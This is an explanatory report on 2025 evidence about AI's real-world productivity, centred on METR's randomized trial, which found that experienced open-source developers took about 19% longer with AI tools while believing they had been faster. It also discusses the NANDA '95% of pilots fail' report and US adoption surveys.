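# Real-world productivity evidence that cooled AI expectations in 2025

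## What was expected of AI in 2025, and how productivity is measured

Generative AI is software that produces text, code or images on request. The best-known example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022. By early 2025, the heads of the leading AI companies were predicting that such systems would soon do much of the work people do at computers. That summer, several findings seemed to go against these predictions: experienced programmers took longer on their work with AI tools than without, a much-quoted report put the share of organizations getting no return from generative AI at 95%, and a US government survey showed AI use slipping at large firms. These findings differ in kind and quality, and they address different questions.

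### The claims of early 2025

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made one of the year's first predictions in *Reflections*, a post published on his blog on 6 January, according to NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?*. He believed that 2025 might see the first AI agents "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of ...". Agents are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, using tools, with little human input. The prediction is hard to score because it is hedged with "may" and doesn't quantify the change. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, soon gave examples of what he had in mind, such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms, according to Newport's *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, written a year later.

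Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, was more specific. At an event on 10 March, transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he said he expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months and thought it might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. In the same answer, he said a programmer would still have to specify what the software was for, make the overall design decisions and judge whether the design was secure. He thought AI would make people more productive as long as they had to do those parts. He also made a broader, longer-term prediction that in two to four years models would be able to do basically any remote work humans do. He was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident in that, and allowed that progress could stop within months and people could spend the next ten years laughing at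 him.

The most detailed forecast of the period, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), was published on 3 April as a story that narrates the coming years a few months at a time. It predicted that superhuman AI would have a larger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution. In its version of 2025, coding agents take instructions through office chat programs and make substantial changes to software on their own, sometimes saving hours or even days. But it also anticipated, to a fair degree, a disappointing summer for AI at work. The chapter for mid-2025 is titled "Stumbling Agents", and the agents in it are expensive, unreliable and prone to bungling tasks in funny ways.

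Not everyone on the AI 2027 team expected AI to progress as fast as it does in the scenario. Scott Alexander, a team member, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "intelligence explosion" (AI rapidly improving AI) had moved to 2028 while they were writing, and that other members' medians were later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed.

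### Transformative AI, and why programmers mattered so much

Forecasts of this size are often described as forecasts of "transformative AI". The term goes back to Karnofsky (2016), who wrote *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He used it for AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a bigger one. His colleague Luke Muehlhauser later complained in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encountered this definition misunderstood it. The comparison is loose, which may explain the misunderstanding. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists Karnofsky's own examples, including AI that outperforms people in a wide array of jobs and AI that makes major contributions to science, but objects that it is still far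 from obvious how such advances would add up to change on that scale. The usable part of the definition is a change in the economy, or in the pace of science, as large as the one industrialization brought. A chatbot that saved every office worker an hour a week would fall far short of that.

The usual argument for how coding assistants could lead to an industrial revolution by 2030 is a feedback loop. AI researchers spend much of their time writing and fixing software, so a tool that makes them faster brings the next model sooner, and that model is a better tool. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* bases its dates on one stage of this loop, the "superhuman coder". This is an AI system that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. The scenario includes a milder speedup before that stage. By early 2026, its fictional leading company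 makes algorithmic progress 50% faster than it would without AI assistants, or a year's worth of progress in eight months. The factor by which AI tools speed up the development of better AI is called AI research acceleration.

Doubling the speed of programmers need not double the speed of AI research, because programming is only part of research and experiments also need chips and time to run. Still, an acceleration ought to show up early among programmers, which is why METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit concerned about catastrophic risks, timed people as they fixed bugs. METR evaluates what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be. Its *Progress Report* (2025) lists tracking the acceleration of AI research by AI tools as a top priority, and METR regarded its trial with programmers as a promising method for early warning.

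### The summer of 2025

METR published that trial on 10 July. Reuters' *AI slows down some experienced software developers, study finds* (2025) reported the same day that programmers working on projects they knew well took longer when they could use AI.

The 95% report reached the news on 18 August, when Estrada (2025), in *MIT report*, a column for finance chiefs in the magazine *Fortune*, wrote up a study from NANDA, a research initiative at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Investors noticed. By 21 August, as Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, told readers of the same magazine, the shares of many technology companies had fallen sharply that week. (A pilot is a limited trial of a tool inside an organization before general use.)

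On 7 September, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, sent out a short note and a chart, *AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies*, based on the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses. Three days later, and exactly two months after the trial, Lichtenberg (2025), in *‘Human skills’ are at a premium again*, quoted Deutsche Bank's name for the season, "the summer AI turned ugly". He concluded from the Census dip, the 95% report and investors' alarm that many corporations were reassessing what AI was worth to them.

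### Four kinds of evidence

METR ran a randomized trial, a study that assigns people or tasks to conditions by chance. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked each programmer to list real jobs in a project they already worked on, then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each job. Random assignment should make the two groups of jobs about equally hard on average, so if one group takes longer by more than luck would explain, AI is the most likely reason. A trial is the best way to find out whether AI made this work faster or slower for these people, but the result may not apply elsewhere. Becker and colleagues warned against concluding that AI was useless in other settings, or that later models would do no better in the same one.

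Interviews can show why the people who ran a project think it succeeded or stalled, which timing tasks cannot. The NANDA team interviewed 150 leaders, surveyed 350 employees and reviewed 300 public AI deployments. Its lead author, Aditya Challapally, told Estrada that general-purpose tools like ChatGPT suit individuals but stall inside companies because they do not learn from or adapt to the way a company works. This is a useful hypothesis to test. A percentage drawn from the same interviews is less reliable, because it depends on who agreed to talk and what they would admit. Challapally noted that companies were often hesitant to share their failure rates.

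Surveys with proper samples are the natural way to measure how many firms or workers use AI at all. They produce an adoption rate, which means little unless the reader knows what was asked and whether firms or workers were counted. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares several surveys from late 2025. In one, 18% of US firms had adopted AI. In another, 78% of the labor force worked at firms that had. Both can be about right, because firms with 250 or more employees are 0.9% of all US firms but employ 56% of the workers, and the largest firms are the heaviest adopters. The wording of the question also matters. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked about AI "in producing goods or services", so a firm that used it only to draft letters could reasonably have answered no. Adoption rates also don't measure how much a firm uses AI, since a firm where somebody tried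 a tool once in the past two weeks counts the same as one that has reorganized its work around AI.

The last kind of evidence consists of records that organizations produce anyway, such as code submissions, project trackers, payrolls and calendars. These records can show whether an organization produces more overall, which may not happen even when every task goes faster, for instance if the extra code sits waiting for a colleague to review it. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records of about 300 million work events at 718 firms. Because AI use was not randomly assigned, the study compares changes at firms that adopted AI tools early with changes at firms that adopted later or never, a method called difference-in-differences. The method works if the two groups would otherwise have changed in similar ways, which is plausible here but remains an assumption.

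Counts taken from records can also rise without any increase in useful work, because a programmer with an AI tool may write wordier code that does the same thing or split one submission into three. This was one reason Becker and colleagues preferred to time tasks that the programmers had defined in advance. Chen and Stratton dealt with the problem by also counting finished projects and features.

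### Time, speed and error

METR's measure was the change in completion time:

change in completion time = (average time with AI ÷ average time without AI) − 1

If a task takes a programmer 100 minutes by hand and 50 with AI, the change in completion time is 50 ÷ 100 − 1, or −50%. Speed doubles, because the programmer could now do two such tasks in the old time. So "50% less time" means the same as "2x speed", while "50% faster" would mean only 1.5x. The speed multiple is 1 divided by the new time as a share of the old. A −20% change in time is 1.25x speed, −90% is 10x, and METR's +19% is about 0.84x, or some 16% less work per hour. Because time can't fall by more than 100% but speed has no upper limit, large gains look modest when reported as time saved. Becker and colleagues call a fall in time a "speedup" and concede in a footnote that this is "a mild abuse of language".

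Uplift, a related term, is how many times more a person gets done with AI than without it. It equals the speed multiple for a fixed list of tasks, but the two differ when people choose different tasks because they have AI, as some programmers later told METR they did.

By the same arithmetic, Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code did not imply a tenfold productivity gain. Suppose a programmer spends four hours of an eight-hour day writing code and the other four on design, review and meetings. If AI wrote all of the code instantly, the day's work would still take four hours, which is a 50% reduction in time, or a doubling of productivity.

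Many studies ask people how much AI helps them instead of timing their work. These self-reports are hard to get right because people must compare how long a task took with how long it would have taken without AI. The programmers in METR's trial believed afterward that AI had cut their time by 20%. But they had also recorded how long each task took, and by those records, tasks randomly assigned to allow AI took 19% longer than tasks done without it. People can apparently record their hours well enough and still misjudge AI's effect on them.

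METR's 95% confidence interval for the 19% slowdown ran from +2% to +39%. Such an interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. This one lies wholly above zero, though only just, so chance in the random assignment is an unlikely explanation for the slowdown. The size of the slowdown is less certain, since the data fit a trivial delay about as well as a delay of more than a third. METR (2026) reported on a second trial, begun in August 2025, in which ten programmers from the first trial had an estimated speedup of 18% (−18%, with an interval from −38% to +9%). A real gain is the better guess, but the interval includes zero, so the data also fit no gain at all.

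An interval of this kind accounts only for chance, not for selection effects, the distortion that arises when the people or tasks in a study differ from those left out. Selection effects had become METR's main problem by late 2025. Some programmers declined to take part because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and the cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably deterred others. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they were keeping some tasks out of the study. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty by hand.

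A hypothetical example shows how much this can distort the result. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours each, with or without AI, and the other two each take twenty hours by hand or two with AI. The whole list takes 56 hours by hand and 20 with AI, which is 64% less time. If the programmer keeps the two long tasks out of the study because a coin flip might rule out using AI on them, the remaining eight take 16 hours either way, and the measured effect is zero. Recruiting a thousand more programmers who did the same would narrow the confidence interval but leave the estimate wrong. The real distortion was surely milder, since only a minority of people and tasks seem to have been left out, but METR still judged its new data to be "only very weak evidence" of how much more AI was helping than a year before.

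## The METR trial: design and result

When METR recruited programmers for its first trial, none mentioned being reluctant to do half their work without AI, though one participant did after the study ended. The first trial therefore probably lost fewer AI enthusiasts and fewer tasks suited to AI than the second. But it was small, covering 16 programmers and 246 tasks, and it tested the AI tools available from February to June 2025.

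### The programmers and their projects

All 16 developers worked on open-source software, whose code anyone may read and propose changes to. METR recruited them through its own contacts, on Reddit and among active contributors to popular projects on GitHub, a site that hosts code. Fifty-one people filled in an interest survey, and METR chose about 20 who had a long enough record on their project and could take part. Several dropped out early for unrelated reasons. METR also stopped collecting work from three people and left their tasks out of the results, two because their projects had paused development and one for widespread cheating.

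The projects included the compiler for the programming language Haskell and scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library. On average they were about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code, though the average would be nearer half a million without stdlib, a JavaScript library with 8 million lines. The programmers had, on average, worked on their projects for five years and made 1,500 commits (saved changes to the code). Becker (2025), the trial's lead author, said in a talk titled *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality* that they ranked about third on average among their projects' contributors.

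METR paid the programmers $150 an hour. It did not pay by the task because they might then have split their work into smaller pieces or lowered their standards to finish more tasks. Hourly pay, however, gave them no reason to hurry. Becker conceded this in the talk but said he had seen nothing in the recordings of their work to persuade him that they were dawdling. Dawdling would have biased the comparison only if they did it more on the tasks with AI.

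### From task list to coin flip

The trial began with the programmers' task lists, made up of bugs to fix, features to add and similar work. METR asked for at least ten tasks, ideally of no more than two hours each, so programmers broke up many of the bigger jobs. For every task they wrote down two forecasts: how long it would take without AI, and how long it would take if they used AI as well as they could. Only then did METR flip a simulated coin to decide whether the programmer could use AI on it. (METR assigned 25 early tasks by a slightly different random method. Leaving them out gives a slowdown of 20% instead of 19%.)

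One of the stdlib tasks was to fix a function that splits text into sentences. Given "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!", the function returned each extra exclamation mark as a separate sentence. The programmer predicted that the fix would take an hour without AI or 45 minutes with it. The task was randomly assigned to be done without AI, and it took 24 minutes.

The programmers listed their tasks before a coin flip decided which ones they would do with AI, so they couldn't adjust the tasks to fit the result. Had they known the result while writing their lists, they could have made the comparison unfair by choosing boilerplate for the AI tasks and subtle bugs for the others, or by cutting the AI tasks into smaller pieces.

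Programmers notoriously underestimate how long their work will take, but *Not So Fast* (Newman, 2025) points out that those in the trial forecast their task times before they knew whether they would have AI, so their optimism should affect both groups equally and cancel out. That makes the forecast without AI a usable measure of how hard each task was.

### What the programmers could use

On tasks where METR forbade AI, the programmers could not use chatbots, coding agents or AI autocomplete, which suggests code as they type. They could still use ordinary search engines, some of which use AI. People who watched screen recordings of 54 such tasks found three on which the programmer had used AI anyway, at least once apparently by accident. Such lapses make the two groups of tasks more alike, so they would tend to shrink any measured difference between them.

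On the other tasks, the programmers could use any AI tool they liked, or none. They used none in about 16% of the recordings METR analyzed from these tasks. The trial therefore measured the effect of being allowed to use AI. A slowdown is rather odd, since an option people are free to decline shouldn't slow them down. Becker at first suspected that something was wrong with the experiment.

The programmers mostly used Cursor Pro, and METR gave a subscription to those without one. Cursor is a code editor with AI built in. The user types a request, the AI model searches the project, edits files and runs commands, and the user accepts or rejects its changes. The models were mainly Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best available in February and March 2025, when the programmers did most of the tasks. Nearly all the programmers (93%) had used tools like ChatGPT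 before, but only 44% had used Cursor. METR trained everyone on a half-hour call and checked that they could ask Cursor for a change to their own project, accept it and undo it.

### How METR recorded time

The programmers themselves reported the hours they spent actively working on each task, in two parts. The first ran until they submitted a pull request, a proposed change that another contributor usually reviews before it goes into the project. The second covered any fixes the reviewer asked for. If the reviewer took three days to reply and the fixes then took 20 minutes, only the 20 minutes counted. Including the review stage was sensible because sloppy AI code could otherwise have appeared to save time when it had only postponed work.

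About 12% of tasks had not been reviewed when the study ended. Becker and colleagues assigned these the average review time for tasks of the same kind (AI allowed or forbidden). They also tested much more extreme assumptions, giving every unreviewed AI-allowed task an hour of fixes and the other unreviewed tasks none, or the reverse. The estimated slowdown stayed between 14% and 23%.

METR checked the times the programmers reported against the screen recordings. On tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% based on video length and 24% based on the reported times.

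### Forecasts, beliefs and the measured result

The programmers finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with it disallowed. The imbalance could be due to chance, since assigning tasks by a fair coin would produce one at least this large about 10% of the time (p = 0.10). Unfinished tasks explain little of it. Of the 13 tasks that programmers committed to but did not finish, six allowed AI and seven did not.

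The developers forecast that the 246 tasks would take an average of about 112 minutes each without AI and 85 with it, a saving of 24%. In an exit survey, METR asked them how much AI had changed the time their tasks took, as a single number (2 for twice as fast, 0.5 for twice as slow). Their answers averaged to a saving of 20%, so their estimates had changed little after months of timing their own work.

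METR had also asked outsiders to predict the result: 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning, some of them from leading AI companies. They read a detailed description of the trial, including a list of the projects, and METR paid them according to how accurate their predictions were. The basic reward was $50 × (1 − error²), where the error was in the ratio of time without AI to time with it. An expert who predicted 39% less time would have earned about $18, while one who predicted no effect would have earned about $49. The experts also read that only 25% of the programmers had used Cursor, a preliminary figure that turned out to be too low. If anything, that should have made them more cautious, but they were still more optimistic than the programmers.

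For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the estimates work out as follows:

| Estimate | Change in completion time | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast | −24% | 76 |
| Programmers' belief afterward | −20% | 80 |
| Economics experts' forecast | −39% | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 |
| Measured | +19% (+2% to +39%) | 119 (102 to 139) |

The misjudgment is better established than the slowdown. The lower end of the measured range, 102 minutes, is barely a slowdown, but it is 22 minutes more than the programmers believed and about 40 more than the experts predicted. METR (2025) considered a headline built around "Developers Overestimate Speedup" for this reason, and because it thought the overestimates were more likely than the slowdown to occur in other settings. It decided to report the slowdown prominently anyway, because many of its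 researchers thought AI was advancing quickly, and METR reasoned that if they were overrating AI, playing down the result would mislead people.

The programmers had a fair idea of which tasks would be long and which would be short. The correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for those without (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). They also had some idea of where AI would help, since it did not slow them down on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of their time. They expected AI to save time on average, but it slowed them down. The estimates for individual programmers show a slowdown for three-quarters of them, though each estimate comes from only about 15 tasks and could easily be wrong.

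### How the 19% was calculated

A plain comparison of the two averages gives a much bigger slowdown. Tasks with AI allowed took 34% longer than tasks without it. Part of this was bad luck with the coin, which happened to send slightly harder tasks to the AI group. Going by the programmers' forecasts, those tasks would have taken 116 minutes on average without AI, against 106 for the others. A difference of that size is nothing unusual (p = 0.28), but it inflates the gap. A rough correction is to divide it out:

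1.34 ÷ (116 ÷ 106) ≈ 1.22

That leaves a slowdown of about 22%. Becker and colleagues made the correction more carefully, with a regression, which finds the formula of a chosen form that best fits the data:

log T = a + b·AI + d·log(forecast time without AI) + error

Here T is the time a task took, and AI is 1 if the programmer could use AI and 0 if not. The regression estimates a, b and d from the data, and the error term covers everything else that made a task quicker or slower than expected. Undoing the logarithms turns the sum into a product:

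T = exp(a) × exp(b·AI) × (forecast time without AI)^d × exp(error)

The computer scientist Ben Recht put this more simply in his blog post *Are developers finally out of a job* (2025), where the time equals the programmer's estimate multiplied by a factor for AI and by a random "fudge factor". His version sets d to 1, so a task with twice the forecast takes twice as long. METR estimated d from the data, in case programmers misjudge long tasks differently from short ones.

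The analysis uses logarithms because the tasks ranged from minutes to hours, and a few very long tasks can dominate a plain average. On a logarithmic scale, going from 10 minutes to 12 counts the same as going from 100 to 120, since both are 20% increases.

Take two tasks with the same forecast, one with AI allowed and one without. The formula for the first has an extra factor of exp(b), and the rest is the same apart from the random error. The change in completion time is therefore

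exp(b) − 1

A later reanalysis, *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, lists b as about 0.174, with a 95% range from 0.019 to 0.329. Since exp(0.174) is 1.19, this is the 19% slowdown, and the range converts to +2% to +39%. It extends further above 19% than below it because converting a symmetrical logarithmic range to percentages stretches the upper half.

Adding the forecasts to the regression corrects for chance imbalances in the random assignment and also makes the estimate of b more precise. Much of the variation in T comes from some jobs being bigger than others, and the forecasts account for a good part of that variation.

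Converting b to an average slowdown this way assumes that the random errors follow the same distribution with and without AI. If AI made completion times more erratic, with some tasks going very fast and others taking very long, exp(b) would describe a typical task reasonably well but understate the effect on the average. That could partly explain why the rough correction gives 22% and the regression 19%, though a three-point difference hardly needs explaining.

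Recht thought the assumptions were not literally true. The programmers chose the order of their tasks, so fatigue or practice from one task could affect the next, and METR's error bars don't account for that. He doubted that an experiment designed this way could measure the slowdown precisely, and would have preferred a simple report of the averages and spread in the two groups. His complaint about precision is fair, but the simple averages show a larger slowdown of 34%, so the regression didn't create the effect. Recht also asked METR to publish the individual task times so that others could run their own checks, and METR's full dataset is now public.

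Another reason to be careful with the error bars is that the 246 tasks came from only 16 people. Tasks done by the same person may resemble one another, in which case the data contain less information than 246 unrelated tasks would. Becker and colleagues recalculated the interval in several ways that allow for this. Most gave similar results, but one, which repeatedly drew a random set of programmers and then a random set of their tasks, gave a somewhat wider interval. The widening matters because the lower end was only +2%, close to no effect.

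### Where the time went

METR also paid people who knew how to program to watch the screen recordings and label what the programmers were doing, to within about ten seconds. They labeled 128 recordings totaling 143 hours, or 29% of the time the programmers worked. METR then discarded recordings that showed cheating, had more than a tenth of the video broken, or differed in length by more than 20% from the time the programmer had reported. That left 74 recordings, 44 of which showed tasks where AI was allowed.

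With AI, the programmers spent smaller shares of their time writing code and reading or looking things up, as the tools are meant to allow. But they also had to write prompts, wait for the AI to respond (about 4% of their time), and review and clean up its output (about 9%). The labelers counted cleaning up AI code separately from writing code, so the 9% includes repairs to mostly usable AI drafts. The programmers also spent somewhat more of their time idle, with no activity on the screen.

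These are shares of total time, which was longer with AI. An activity that took 10% of the time in both groups would take 10 minutes of a 100-minute task but 12 minutes of a 119-minute one. Newman adjusted for this and concluded that the programmers spent about as long on testing, debugging and managing versions of the code as they did without AI, and considerably longer idle. He suspected that waiting for the AI made them lose their flow. They saved a moderate amount of time on writing and research, but spent more than that on prompting, waiting and reviewing.

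The recordings are not a random sample of the work. Labeling is slow and expensive, so METR had the shorter videos labeled first, and its researchers told Newman that many of the tasks with the largest slowdowns are missing from the breakdown. Programmers also often left the recorder off when making small changes after a review. The figures of 4% and 9% therefore mostly describe the shorter tasks, and the split between waiting, reviewing and idling may have been different on the long tasks that AI slowed the most.

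## Why the developers were slower, and how far the result carries

The screen recordings show how the programmers spent their time, but not why a tool they were free to ignore made them slower. To find the reason, Becker and colleagues listed 21 features of the trial that might have contributed and checked each against the recordings, the surveys, the programmers' notes and subsets of the tasks. They concluded that five probably contributed and six probably did not, and they could not tell about the other ten. Accounts of the trial differ on the total because the first version of the paper, from July 2025, listed only 20. The researchers later added the possibility that heavy AI users were less willing to sign up, a problem METR ran into when it repeated the trial.

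These explanations are much less certain than the 19% figure. The study randomly assigned which tasks allowed AI, but not which tasks were familiar or which programmers already knew Cursor, so a difference between two such groups may have some other cause. The groups are also small, and dividing 246 tasks in enough ways will produce a few differences by chance. Becker and colleagues describe what they found as "speculative, suggestive evidence".

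### The five likely causes

The best-supported cause is that the programmers knew their code well. For the later half of the tasks, METR had them rate, before the coin flip, their experience with that type of task (from 1 to 5) and how much they would have to look up. AI slowed them more on tasks they rated 4 or 5 for experience and on tasks they could do from memory. Their notes fit this pattern. One programmer, new to Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at set points, such as when someone saves a change), thought the task would have taken three more hours without AI. Another learned from Cursor about a function in the project's own code. But a third wrote that for the maintainer of a very specialized part of the code, "there is no way agent mode can do better than me". If familiarity is the explanation, the slowdown is due as much to how fast these programmers work without AI as to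 how badly the AI performed.

A related cause is unwritten knowledge. One programmer compared the AI to a new contributor who doesn't pick the right place to make a change. Another knew that an odd-looking line had to stay because of an unusual case involving older versions, and found such details very hard to explain to the model. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence consists entirely of such remarks, and nobody measured how much unwritten knowledge each task required.

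The size of the projects probably mattered too. One programmer thought a reorganization of the code was "too big" for the AI, which introduced as many errors as it fixed. Another saw it start editing random parts of a long file. Becker and colleagues also point out that earlier trials, which found that AI saved time, used small, new projects. That comparison is suggestive at best, since those trials also used different people, tools and tasks.

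The AI's output was also unreliable. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, based on data from the 13 whose subscriptions METR provided. A programmer might reject two suggestions and accept the third, so this doesn't mean that AI failed on more than half of the tasks. Accepted suggestions still took work. Three-quarters of the programmers said they read every line of AI code, all of them said they had to modify it, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then threw the code away and solved the problem by hand.

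Whether 44% is too low depends on how long an attempt takes and how much time a usable answer saves. Suppose it takes 10 minutes to write a request, wait for the answer and check it, and a usable answer saves 20 minutes of work. The programmer breaks even if half of the answers are usable. At 44%, ten requests take 100 minutes and save 88. At 60%, they save 120. The times are made up, but the example shows how a modest improvement in reliability could turn a slowdown into a speedup. This is one reason to expect results like METR's to go out of date quickly.

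The fifth cause, over-optimism, explains why the programmers kept using AI, though it wouldn't slow anyone down by itself. Someone who knew that ten requests took 100 minutes and saved 88 would write the code by hand, but the programmers thought AI was saving them time, both before and after the trial. Without some explanation like this, it is hard to see why people would keep choosing an optional tool that made them slower, unless they liked it for some other reason.

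### Were they just bad at using Cursor?

Nearly all the programmers had used chatbots, but 56% had never used Cursor, and the technology entrepreneur Emmett Shear argued that the two skills are not very similar. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, surveyed the reactions to the study in *On METR's AI Coding RCT*. He thought this was by far the strongest counterargument and credited Shear with being the first prominent person to lay it out in full.

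Becker and colleagues tested whether inexperience with Cursor explained the slowdown. AI slowed programmers with prior Cursor experience about as much as those without it. Excluding up to the first eight AI tasks each programmer did made no meaningful difference. Programmers also showed no clear improvement over their first 50 hours of using Cursor, when beginners on a steep learning curve should improve quickly.

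The data for programmers with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience at first seemed to support the objection. Only one programmer was in that group, and AI appeared to cut their time by about 25%. After the paper came out, a second programmer told METR that they had made a mistake in their survey answers and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed this person down. With both programmers included, the estimate for the experienced group is about zero, but two people are too few to settle much. Becker and colleagues also warn that heavy users might look faster with AI partly because they have become slower without it.

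A statistician who had advised METR replied to Mowshowitz that 14 of the 16 programmers rated themselves average or better at using Cursor by the end. This is weak evidence, because the same programmers had just misjudged whether Cursor was saving them time. METR's staff had a similar impression from the recordings, which is slightly stronger evidence. One of METR's researchers made a better argument in an online discussion, pointing out that some earlier studies found speedups among programmers who had no more experience with their tools than METR's programmers did. Inexperience alone therefore can't explain why METR's result was different.

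But the statistician also conceded to the critics that a skilled user can always stop using the tool when it isn't helping, so with enough experience the slowdown should disappear. The trial gives little idea of how much experience that would take. Mowshowitz wanted the trial repeated with developers who had all spent at least a few weeks working full time with such tools.

### Checks on the measurement

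Several less interesting explanations would make the slowdown an accident of how METR ran the trial. Most of them did not hold up well:

- **An unfamiliar editor.** Some programmers used Cursor for the AI tasks and their usual editor for the rest. Among those who used similar editors for both, the slowdown was 24%.
- **Weak models.** The programmers mostly used some of the best models of the time, though much better ones came out within months.
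- **Badly reported times.** The recordings gave nearly the same slowdown as the programmers' own times (25% against 24%). Both figures are above 19% because they cover only the tasks with usable recordings.
- **Unfinished reviews.** Even extreme assumptions about the missing review times left a slowdown of at least 14%. For the average task, fixes after review took 15 minutes with AI and 9 without, a difference that could easily be chance.

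Unfinished tasks are a little more worrying. Among programmers who finished everything METR assigned them, the slowdown was 21%, close to the main result. But leaving out only the three people who failed to finish some of their no-AI tasks raises it to 42%. This doesn't suggest that AI sped up the work, but it shows how much the estimate can depend on a few people.

The programmers also deliberately abandoned another 24 tasks, 11 of them because they were too hard. If AI made people more willing to persevere with hard tasks, more of those tasks would have stayed in the AI group, making the slowdown look too big. The programmers told METR that the AI rules had not affected which tasks they gave up on, and METR found no sign of such an effect when it reviewed the tasks by hand.

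The programmers may also have done more work on each task when they had AI. They wrote 47% more code when AI was allowed, for each hour they had forecast a task would take without it. Two of them described making improvements they might otherwise have skipped. If that was common, the extra time had some benefit. However, the difference in code could be chance (p = 0.16), longer code isn't necessarily better, and programmers who said their AI tasks had grown were slowed less than the others. Becker and colleagues left this explanation in the unclear group, which seems right.

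### Sixteen people, small tasks and unusual projects

METR randomized tasks rather than people, so the same 16 developers worked both with AI and without it. Recht objected to calling the study a randomized controlled trial because it had no control group. This matters less than it may seem, because the tasks done without AI served as the control group, and comparing developers with themselves avoids the risk that one group happens to contain better programmers.

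The small number of people is a bigger problem for generalizing. METR did not choose its 16 programmers at random from a larger population, so its main confidence interval describes only the uncertainty about AI's effect on these programmers' work. Becker and colleagues' alternative intervals don't solve this, because calculating the interval differently doesn't make a hand-picked group representative.

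The trial also couldn't be blind, since the programmers knew whether they could use AI. Several said that being in an experiment sometimes led them to overuse it. Those who told METR afterwards that they had experimented with AI or used it as much as possible had a somewhat larger slowdown than those who had used it as normal, but the difference wasn't clear. The programmers' expectations could also have affected the times they reported, but since they expected AI to help, this would more likely have hidden a slowdown than created one.

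The tasks were smaller than usual because METR asked for jobs of two hours or less. One programmer described them as the usual work "but sampled from the small end". The tasks also excluded code review and design discussions. Becker and colleagues were unsure which way this would push the result, because both AI and experts do better on small, clearly defined jobs.

Some programmers narrowed the range of tasks further through their choices of what to submit. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, Ruby, a participant who works on the code of the web forum LessWrong, describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. Ruby also held back large, open-ended new work that was hard to describe in advance, and thought AI might have helped more with that work. Ruby made these choices before the coin flip, so the comparison between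 the listed tasks was still fair, but the trial can't show how much AI would have helped with the tasks left out. METR's second trial had the same problem on a much larger scale.

As for the projects, Becker agreed that "our setting was weird", in a remark Mowshowitz quotes. Most software isn't ten years old with a million lines of code, and most programmers aren't among the top few contributors to what they work on. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large speedups on small new projects or unfamiliar code. So the objection is correct, but it applies more to some of the headlines about the trial than to the trial itself.

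### What other trials might find

METR's interval of +2% to +39% also leaves out how much the effect of AI varies between settings. The later reanalysis of the trial tried to put a number on this. In simplified form, and on a logarithmic scale, it treats a trial's result as a sum:

measured effect = average effect across settings + difference due to this setting + chance error

METR's interval covers only chance error. Variation in results between settings can't be estimated from a single trial, so the analyst used typical amounts of variation from two collections of randomized trials, one in medicine and one in economics.

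The borrowed variation makes a big difference. METR's estimate of 0.174 has a standard error of about 0.08. Suppose the effect also varies between settings with a standard deviation of 0.30, which is near the middle of the estimates based on economics trials. The combined uncertainty is √(0.08² + 0.30²), or about 0.31, and the 95% range for the average effect becomes

0.174 ± 1.96 × 0.31, or about −0.43 to +0.78

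Converted to percentages, that range is roughly −35% to +120%. The reanalysis also accounts for uncertainty about the standard deviation, which widens the range to −55% to +193%. On average across settings, AI could therefore cut completion times by more than half or almost triple them.

This range is for the average effect, although the reanalysis presents it more loosely as a range of results that repeated trials might produce. The same model gives an even wider range for one new trial, from about −71% to +351%.

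The reanalysis puts the probability of a slowdown, on average across settings, between 66% and 79%, depending on the assumptions. For the 16 programmers in the trial, the estimate hardly changed, and the probability of a slowdown stayed above 97%. The trial is therefore fairly strong evidence about the people METR studied but rather weak evidence about programmers in general, even those using the same early-2025 tools.

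The exact ranges shouldn't be taken too seriously, because the effects of coding tools may not vary between settings by the same amount as the effects of drugs. The analyst suspected they vary more, which would make the ranges too narrow. But the upper end seems implausible, because people would surely notice if an optional tool made their work take three times as long.

### Why they thought they were faster

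The programmers did not notice the 19% slowdown, however, and believed AI had cut their time by 20%. They must have misjudged how long the work took with AI, how long it would have taken without it, or both. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it. If a programmer remembered the 119 minutes correctly and still thought AI had saved 20%, they must have thought the task would have taken about 149 minutes without AI (119 ÷ 0.8).

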